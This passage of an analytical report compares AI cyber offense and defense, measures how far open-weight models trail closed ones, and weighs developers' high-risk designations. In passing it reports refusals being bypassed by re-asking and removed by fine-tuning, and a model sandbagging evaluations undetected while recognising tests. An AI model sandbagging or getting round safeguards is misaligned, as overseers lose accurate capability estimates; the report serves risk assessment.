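Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tried to compare AI offense and defense directly. They ran 23 contests between pairs of AI teams, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team got an identical vulnerable machine and had 15 minutes to protect it and break into the other team's. The defending agents had full administrative access to their own machine, while the attacking agents had only the opponent's network address.

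| Result | Share of the 46 team runs |
|---|---|
| Attackers got into the other machine | 28.3% |
| Defenders patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defenders patched a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defenders also kept the attackers out completely | 15.2% |

Defending agents had a statistically significant lead over attackers when any patch counted as a success. The lead disappeared when defenders also had to keep services running, because they often broke something else while fixing the flaw. Attackers then led by about four percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

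The result still doesn't show that the two sides were equal. With only 46 runs, the true gap could be from about 14 points in the defenders' favor to 22 points in the attackers' favor. The researchers also made success harder for the defenders but not for the attackers. If an attack had counted as a success only when the team captured a flag, the attackers would have succeeded in six of 46 runs, or 13%.

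The study is useful mainly as an early example of how to test both sides together. The model is now old, and people sometimes had to guide the agents. Two of the seven researchers, including the lead author, are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. Each team also had only one machine to patch, so the contest left out the slowest part of real defense, which is patching many machines.

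### When to count a discovery score on each side

A score for finding software flaws measures steps that attackers and defenders share. Whether the skill counts as offense or defense therefore depends on who can run the model on the software first and whether fixes will reach the affected machines before attackers exploit the flaws.

- **Count it as defense** when developers can search the software before attackers do and can fix every copy quickly. This is true of code that nobody has released yet, and often of online services that a company runs on its own machines.
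- **Count it as offense** when attackers can use the model and the owners can't or won't install fixes, as with unsupported equipment.
- **Count it on both sides** when attackers and defenders both have capable models and fixes take weeks or months to spread. Most widely used software falls into this group. The attackers' side should get credit as soon as they can use the model, and the defenders' side only for fixes that people have installed.

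By this rule, the 948 Linux flaws were a potential gain for defense when OpenAI found them, because outsiders did not have the model. They become an actual gain as phones and servers receive the patches. Any that remain unpatched once attackers have a comparable model also count as a gain for offense.

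## Should the best closed model or the best open-weight model set the baseline?

A capability counts toward offense once attackers can use a model that has it. The two models that solved AISI's hardest cyber range are closed, so attackers can use them only through OpenAI's service. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind. An offense-defense comparison will look much more alarming if it takes its offensive score from the closed models.

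### The case for each baseline

The best closed model shows what is possible. A state might build something similar, an insider might misuse internal access, and a thief might copy the weights. The NCSC considers it highly likely that by 2027 AI will help skilled attackers who can fine-tune models or build their own to find and exploit zero-days. Scores for open-weight models would not reflect much of what such attackers can do.

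Ordinary criminals also get some use out of closed models, because safeguards are uneven and sometimes fail. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* noted in September 2026 that most documented criminal use so far had involved closed models. Closed models may be overrepresented in these cases, partly because their developers monitor users and publish reports, while nobody monitors a private copy of an open-weight model.

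Anyone can use the best open-weight model without being monitored or risking loss of access. Users can also modify it to remove its safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Sometimes users hardly need to remove the safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

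The closed score is therefore the better baseline for states and other attackers with special access. The open-weight score is a minimum for everyone else, and the baseline for a criminal who can get past some safeguards is somewhere between the two. The closed score matters when planning for any attacker, because open-weight models have so far caught up with each level after a delay, called the open-weight lag.

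### How testers measure the lag

If an open-weight model comes out on date T with score s, then

lag = T − release date of the first closed model that scored at least s

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4-Pro and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

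The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

This range describes the best open-weight model better than it describes V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for cyber, so V4-Pro's lag there was more than seven months. The evidence that the lag has narrowed is also fairly thin, because it depends on two models and only eight of the 70 tasks are at the expert level. But AISI found the same matches when it used all 96 of its tasks and 50 million tokens, so the low token cap probably didn't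 cause the result.

Small differences in score can change the lag a lot. Suppose closed models score 40% in January, 55% in March and 70% in June, and an open-weight model comes out in August. If it scores 54%, the first closed model to do as well is the one from March, so the formula gives a lag of five months. If it scores 56%, the match is the June model, and the lag is two months. AISI reduces this problem by looking for closed models with comparable performance instead of applying a strict cutoff.

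The lag can also understate how long defenders had to prepare. If the August model is the first open-weight model to pass 40%, it also gives open-weight users a capability that closed models had in January. Defenders had seven months to prepare for it, rather than the five months implied by the lag.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help if failures are partly random, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

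### Kimi K3 and the choice of measure

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that the model was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks.

K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so by this measure the lag was only about three months. Mythos Preview's first checkpoint succeeded in three of ten attempts, and two equally capable models could easily get one and three successes by chance. But by July, the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

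The gap was much wider in exploit writing. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The model gets partial credit for each stage it completes toward a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports average scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for K3 and 76.2% for the leading American models.

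The last stage is to make the browser run code the attacker has chosen. K3 did this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did it for 20 on average. If the 41 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, K3's true success rate would probably be below about 7%.

The assessment doesn't identify the older closed model that K3 matched on ExploitBench, so it can't be used to work out a lag for exploit writing. A social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* lists scores of 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. Both models date from April. If those scores are comparable, K3 was still behind what closed models could do three months earlier.

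CAISI also placed American and Chinese models on a common scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves 71% of tasks, a model 400 points below it solves about 20%. Both countries' best models have improved since early 2025, but the Chinese ones have stayed behind. K3's position on the scale is uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone. The chart compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open-weight ones, so it doesn't directly measure the open-weight lag.

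In older results, too, the gap between open-weight and closed models depended on the test. In late 2025, CAISI reported that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 49.5% on Cybench, slightly above Claude Opus 4's 46.9%. On CVE-Bench, however, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%.

As of late November 2026, AISI listed no cyber test of an open-weight model after K3, but others have published newer results. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on a cyber index from the research organization Epoch AI, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

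| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 70 cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's 70 cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones, average progress | DeepSeek V4-Pro | more than 7 months |
| The Last Ones, first completion | Kimi K3 | about 3 months |
| ExploitBench | Kimi K3 | probably more than 3 months |
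| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

In November, Mediafax relayed a WIRED story about the evaluation company Vals testing models on two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model with restricted access, achieved 81%. In the harder scenario, which required moving from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 goals and OpenAI's achieved 27. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's. The score gaps look small, but the article doesn't show how many months behind DeepSeek's model is, because it gives no scores for older closed models.

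Someone preparing for the first successful misuse of an open-weight model might reasonably plan on having three months, but probably has longer to prepare for attackers who need dependable exploits.

### Could better elicitation close the gap?

These lags may be too long, because testers may put less work into open-weight models than attackers will. Anyone can spend months fine-tuning an open-weight model and building a scaffold for it. AISI didn't fine-tune the models in its July study or build scaffolds specifically for them, and it says it probably slightly underestimated what they can do.

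Even a modest underestimate of an open-weight model's capability could matter. AISI has estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. If better elicitation made an open-weight model's horizon 25% longer and left closed models unchanged, the lag would shrink by about a month and a half. If better elicitation doubled the horizon, the lag would shrink by 4.7 months, more than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6. But many elicitation techniques would also help closed models. Fine-tuning is the main exception, because outsiders can usually do it freely only with open weights.

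The most thorough public test of this comes from OpenAI. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained it on biology and hacking.

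The results differed between the two fields. Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it got better at using a web browser. The model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat o3 by one point on the fourth. On SecureBio's tests, it was about level with o3 on average.

Hacking scores hardly changed. After training on 264 challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. Other techniques added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero on the cyber ranges.

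OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI was judging its own release, but it also published the evaluation's limitations. The training datasets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers underestimated the worst-case abilities of rival open-weight models because they did not fine-tune them.

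Most of the hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too soon. More hacking practice does little for a model with those problems. Newer models manage long tasks much better, so they might gain more from the same training. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long attack going. In the second case, a better scaffold might get it past step 11.

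So AISI's "slightly" is plausible for cyber, but the best evidence for it comes from a model more than a year old. For biology, a released model's refusals can hide much of what a modified copy would do.

### Can developers leave dangerous skills out?

A developer could make an open-weight model safer by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. In August 2025, AISI reported that filtering could resist hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than defenses added after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the study behind this claim, language models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

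The computing is cheap, even though these numbers sound large. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that someone with suitable data could undo that safeguard for less than $100. In their own experiments, which AISI and its partners published in October, they also trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data.

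As the models grew, the unfiltered ones got much better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. The filtered ones improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The 36% is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%, and most of the shortfall was in one family of viruses.

But fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance, and the computing cost at most about $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and the largest model had three billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models. An attacker would also need the removed data and some machine-learning skill, so filtering could still stop many amateurs. But a filtered model's score at release is too low a baseline for what more capable attackers could do with it.

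### The adaptation buffer

Policy researcher Helen Toner popularized a way to turn the lag into a planning tool. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the observation that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Trying to keep that level from spreading indefinitely would become steadily more invasive and less effective. She proposes using the time before it spreads, the adaptation buffer, to make society harder to harm:

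buffer = date the capability becomes widely available − date defenders can clearly foresee it

The buffer gets longer if developers delay open releases or testers give earlier warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues for reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent.

The NCSC has applied this reasoning to GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security quotes the agency's Peter Haigh as expecting open models to have comparable cyber capabilities "during 2027". He cites a lag of four to six months, slightly shorter than the range AISI published in July. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra apparently followed in mid-November. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from early December, says it had come out two weeks earlier. The table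 adds each published lag to both release dates.

| Assumed lag | Open match for GPT-6 Astra | Open match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 months (NCSC) | January–March 2027 | mid-March to mid-May 2027 |
| 4–7 months (AISI, July 2026) | January–April 2027 | mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
| 6–7 months (Epoch AI) | March–April 2027 | mid-May to mid-June 2027 |
| 6–10 months (AISI, most of 2025) | March–July 2027 | mid-May to mid-September 2027 |

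All these dates fit Haigh's much looser forecast of "during 2027", which would hold for Astra with any lag from about four months to almost 16. An organization that reads that forecast as "some time next year" could be unprepared if the match comes in January.

The buffer is also shorter for anyone who missed the early signs. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. If that was a company's first clear warning, a lag of four to seven months from Astra's release leaves the company one to four months.

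Organizations can put some defenses in place in that time. Haigh advises them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to take old ones offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Repairing open-source software takes far longer. At the recent rate of about three fixes a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear Anthropic's backlog of reported flaws, although some reports will never need a fix.

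AISI's lag also applies only to cyber. Toner lists biological defenses such as stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring, but the cyber figures don't show how much time there is to build them.

### What could break the estimate

The dates depend on open-weight developers repeating the latest closed advances as quickly as they repeated earlier ones. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict this, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched came before the large jumps of April 2026. If the lag is still four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. K3 completed the same range in July, but less reliably than Mythos Preview's later checkpoint, and no government test since then has shown whether another model has caught up.

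The lag could also depend on how open-weight developers train their models. A US science adviser has accused Moonshot AI of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this might explain K3's weak exploit scores, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and the copied outputs would therefore contain few good examples. This is speculation based on an allegation, but if it is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open ones, and weaker safeguards would shorten the lag.

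The buffer could end immediately if a closed model were stolen and leaked. Toner raises the possibility that a new elicitation technique could make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which could have a similar effect. But if leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their weights, the buffer could last much longer than the table suggests.

### Comparing each release with the last one

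Developers sometimes use a third baseline, the best open-weight model already available. OpenAI relied partly on this comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss. Another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests, so OpenAI judged that the release would add little risk.

Using the best open-weight model as the baseline makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one can already be downloaded. But this approach can fail over many releases. If each new model scores three points above the last, no single release looks important, but after ten of them the open-weight level has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering the absolute risk as well. If a developer decides in advance what level of capability is too dangerous to release, that threshold doesn't move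 with each new model.

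## What does it signal when a developer declares a model high-risk?

Several AI companies have set thresholds in advance for declaring a model high-risk, in the safety frameworks that contain their if-then commitments. When a company announces that a model has reached a threshold, it has often decided only that it can't rule the danger out, though the announcement can sound like a measurement.

### What the thresholds require

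OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones create a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent".

| Capability | High | Critical |
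|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without people |
| Cybersecurity | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Attacks hardened systems in new ways without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

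In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a goal.

OpenAI has to protect a High model against theft during development and against misuse before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough.

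To decide whether a model has reached a given level, OpenAI first runs automated tests. These have "indicative thresholds", which are scores OpenAI chose beforehand as signs that a model may have reached the level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for more research. The group then uses "holistic judgment" to make a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The framework doesn't give a probability at which the group must act.

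A high-risk designation describes what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later because it judged the safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, designated only High, refused 59%. An ordinary user could therefore get less help with cyberattacks from a model with a higher designation.

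### What developers have declared

The table lists prominent findings since 2025. "Not ruled out" means the developer acted as a precaution, and "judged met" means it concluded that the model had reached the level.

| Date | Model | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards, mainly because of biological and chemical risks | Not ruled out |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early warning in cyber | Measured, but only against an alert level below the real threshold |
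| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Not ruled out |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Not ruled out |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, before release | Possibly Critical in cyber | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Judged met |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | High in biology | Not ruled out |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical in cyber | Judged met |
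| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | High in biology | Described as met |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | High in self-improvement | Judged met |

The wording can be misleading even within one document. In the summary of its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model reaches the High level in biology. In the detailed section, it explains that it is treating the model as High "precautionarily" and that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. OpenAI's November designations, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also say the models "meet" the biology threshold. That wording alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had stronger evidence than in September.

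Astra's evaluation in cyber shows how close a finding that a developer cannot rule out a capability level can be to a finding that the model has reached it. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Many of the protections were therefore in place or under way when OpenAI concluded, 25 days later, that Astra had met the threshold.

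### Why a company might declare a danger it doubts

Suppose that safeguards cost C, and that a dangerous model released without them causes harm worth L. If the model has a probability p of being dangerous, and the safeguards would prevent a share e of the harm, they are worth having when

p > C / (e × L)

If the harm from a dangerous model would be 20 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent all of it, the company should treat the model as dangerous once the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 5%. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 10%.

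A high-risk designation may only mean that the probability of the model being dangerous is above a low bar. If a company designated ten models and each had a 10% chance of being dangerous, we would expect only one to be dangerous, but the company would still have been right to apply safeguards to all ten.

A decision not to designate a model high-risk is more informative than a decision to designate it. If a company honestly uses a 5% bar, it must be at least 95% confident that an undesignated model is below the threshold. This confidence depends on the tests. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without being detected, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests.

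Astra's biology results illustrate how precaution works in practice. The model refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test | Score | With refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
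| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for practical knowledge only because of the adjustment. That test has 60 questions, so the scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra would have needed to answer at least ten of those 16 questions correctly to reach 80%. That is plausible, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, but OpenAI didn't observe it.

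The bar for acting also depends on what the designation would require. If needless Critical safeguards were four times as burdensome as needless High ones and the possible harm were the same, the 5% bar would rise to 20%. But the harm at the Critical level is supposed to be greater, which would lower the bar again. Thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical designation in biology but isn't confident that they don't. That might well imply a probability above 5%, yet OpenAI left both models at High. It may have thought the probability was lower, or it may want stronger evidence before it declares a model Critical. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published its probability estimate or the bar it uses.

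### Did GPT-6 Astra really meet the Critical threshold?

OpenAI did not describe its cyber finding for Astra as precautionary, so it should have evidence that the model met at least one of the two conditions. But Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI's cooperation, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from its own experts, who had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas or specialist knowledge. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. Starting from an ordinary account, it took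 full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

These are serious zero-day attacks on well-protected software, and the only human input after the initial prompt seems to have been the request to adapt the browser attack. It's less clear that there are enough of them to count as "many". In another OpenAI test, Astra broke 10 of 22 software components like those the company uses internally, and at least nine of the flaws it used were zero-days. But OpenAI doesn't rely on these components alone for security, so breaking them is weak evidence that Astra can break hardened critical systems.

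OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets" and its Critical threshold to "hardened" ones, which suggests that Critical requires success against stronger defenses. The thresholds don't specify how much stronger. OpenAI's public summary of the finding is also looser than the Critical threshold. It describes Astra as able to exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", but omits the threshold's references to critical systems and all severity levels.

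Irregular's result doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim, because the two companies may use "hardened" differently and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. But if Astra could reliably break into many hardened systems, we would expect at least one success against Irregular's most difficult targets. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra didn't succeed in attacking a fully protected target either, and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

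AISI's Zero Energy result, published three months after the designation, is more relevant to the second condition. Given only a goal, the models developed their own techniques to take over a network that AISI describes as hardened. That fits "novel strategies" well but "end-to-end" less well, because the models had a head start inside the network and a narrow goal. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", so the models could probably do more than this test required.

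OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable on a moderate reading of the threshold, but the published evidence falls short of a strict reading, which takes "many" and "hardened" in their strongest sense. OpenAI hardly needed to settle which reading is right to justify the safeguards. Even a 50% chance that Astra met the strict version would favor treating it as Critical as a precaution. The uncertainty matters much more when someone cites the designation as proof of what attackers can now do.

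### Why designations make a poor time series

The table shows about seven months between OpenAI's High and Critical designations in cyber, but its models may have taken more or less time to go from one threshold to the other. The High designation in February was precautionary, while the Critical designation in September was a positive finding. The interval was four months if the February model was actually below the High threshold and a later model crossed it in May, and longer than seven months if an earlier model had already crossed it unnoticed.

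Companies that differ only in caution will also declare at different times. Suppose two companies each develop four successive models with a 3%, 10%, 40% and 90% chance of being above the high-risk threshold. A company that declares a model high-risk once that chance reaches 5% will declare the second model, while a company that waits until the chance is above 50% will declare the fourth. If models come out three months apart, the declarations will be six months apart despite equal progress.

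The levels also mean different things. Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards, while OpenAI's levels describe a capability. Google DeepMind's early warnings come before a model reaches its threshold, to leave time to prepare. OpenAI's High level in biology compares the model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. A new model could therefore qualify without helping a novice any more than last year's models did, so the designation can't show how much danger each new release adds.

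Companies also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The 2025 version dropped the lower two, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and made self-improvement a separate category, so counts of its designations before and after 2025 would not cover the same risks.

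The tests for a capability level can change while its definition stays the same. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to assess High capability in cyber because models had become too good at them. Astra then scored 100% on one of the replacements, ExploitBench, even at its lowest effort setting. OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws, because in one task it failed using the assigned flaw but succeeded using another it recalled. OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 more recent flaws. In biology, it is considering retiring two of the three tests on which Astra passed the High threshold.

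OpenAI is also replacing biology tests for the Critical level, partly because one of them contained a clue to how many correct answers each question had. It based the thresholds for the new tests, which it calls preliminary, partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A different survey could have produced different thresholds, and so different designations for the same scores.

Critical is also the top of OpenAI's scale, so later progress can't raise the designation. On recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It also solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took. Both models have the same cyber designation, as does the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. A chart of designations would be flat from September onwards, even though the models kept improving.

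### Reasons to declare, and reasons not to

The company that builds a model also decides whether to declare it high-risk. That designation can delay a release, annoy customers and attract regulators, so the company has reasons to avoid it. OpenAI's framework leaves room for this, because "holistic judgment" can support either decision when the evidence is mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, faults the sections on safeguards for not setting a level of assurance and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment. The review also raises concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber.

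Developers also have commercial reasons to declare a model high-risk. "Critical" implies that a model is extremely capable, which may appeal to investors and to security teams that want the strongest tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduces Astra as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed, and announces the Critical designation in the next sentence. A company may also declare early to avoid blame if something goes wrong, or to support its case for regulation.

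The same high-risk designation could later come with weaker protections because of a competitor's actions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to relax its own. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

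### Why they still deserve some weight

The best argument for paying attention to high-risk designations is that they come with delays and restrictions, and a company that only wanted to advertise its model would have easier ways to do so. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work.

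These burdens weren't all due to the designation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of the company's new safeguards to both the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's possible Critical status. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in, and might have done so even if Astra had been less capable.

Designations also reflect evidence that outsiders can't see. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra attacked because some copies may still be vulnerable, and its public account of the safeguards summarizes a longer internal report. OpenAI also sees some outside evidence before the public does. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment that SecureBio gave OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the release, and published on 2 December.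 It found mixed changes in biology rather than a clear jump, which fits OpenAI's decision to keep the model at High.

Secrecy also makes it harder to catch a mistaken or self-serving designation, so independent tests matter. OpenAI rates the two Astra models Critical and GPT-5.6 Sol High. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, which is some evidence that OpenAI's two cyber levels reflect a real difference in capability. A precautionary designation with no such test behind it is better treated as a record of when a company began to take a danger seriously than as evidence of capability.

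## How well did experts forecast these milestones?

Defenders need time to prepare, so it matters whether anyone can predict when models will reach a dangerous level. Several groups have recorded forecasts, and enough results are in to check some of them. Forecasters mostly underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests of hacking and virology, but they overestimated how well novices using models would do in a laboratory.

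### How researchers collect and score forecasts

In a typical survey, each participant gives a best guess, and sometimes a range they consider 80% likely to contain the answer. The organizers report the median guess. Some surveys include superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

For a yes-or-no question, a common measure of error is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 60% chance to an event that happened scores 0.16, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

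For an 80% range, a standard penalty is

width of the range + 10 × distance from the range to the result

A forecast's penalty is the width of its range plus ten times the distance from the range to the result, in percentage points. The distance is zero if the result falls inside the range. Suppose the result is 82%. A forecaster who gave 40–80% gets a penalty of 60, one who gave 50–70% gets 140, and one who gave 0–100% gets 100. A narrow range therefore gets a low penalty only if it contains the result or comes close to it.

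A forecast can be scored only if people can agree on whether it came true. A forecast that AI will "help someone make a biological weapon" is too vague for that, but anyone can check whether a model has matched a given team on a fixed test. The forecast also needs to specify the test conditions. In spring 2026, AISI estimated the time horizon of frontier models on cyber tasks at roughly two hours or 14 hours, depending on the token budget, so a forecast that didn't specify the budget could be either correct or off by a factor of seven.

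A forecast can also be checked only if the result is published. A 2026 survey asks for the best score on an OpenAI test of AI research skill. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026*, a prediction market on the same question, resolves as ambiguous if no 2026 results are published.

### The virology test

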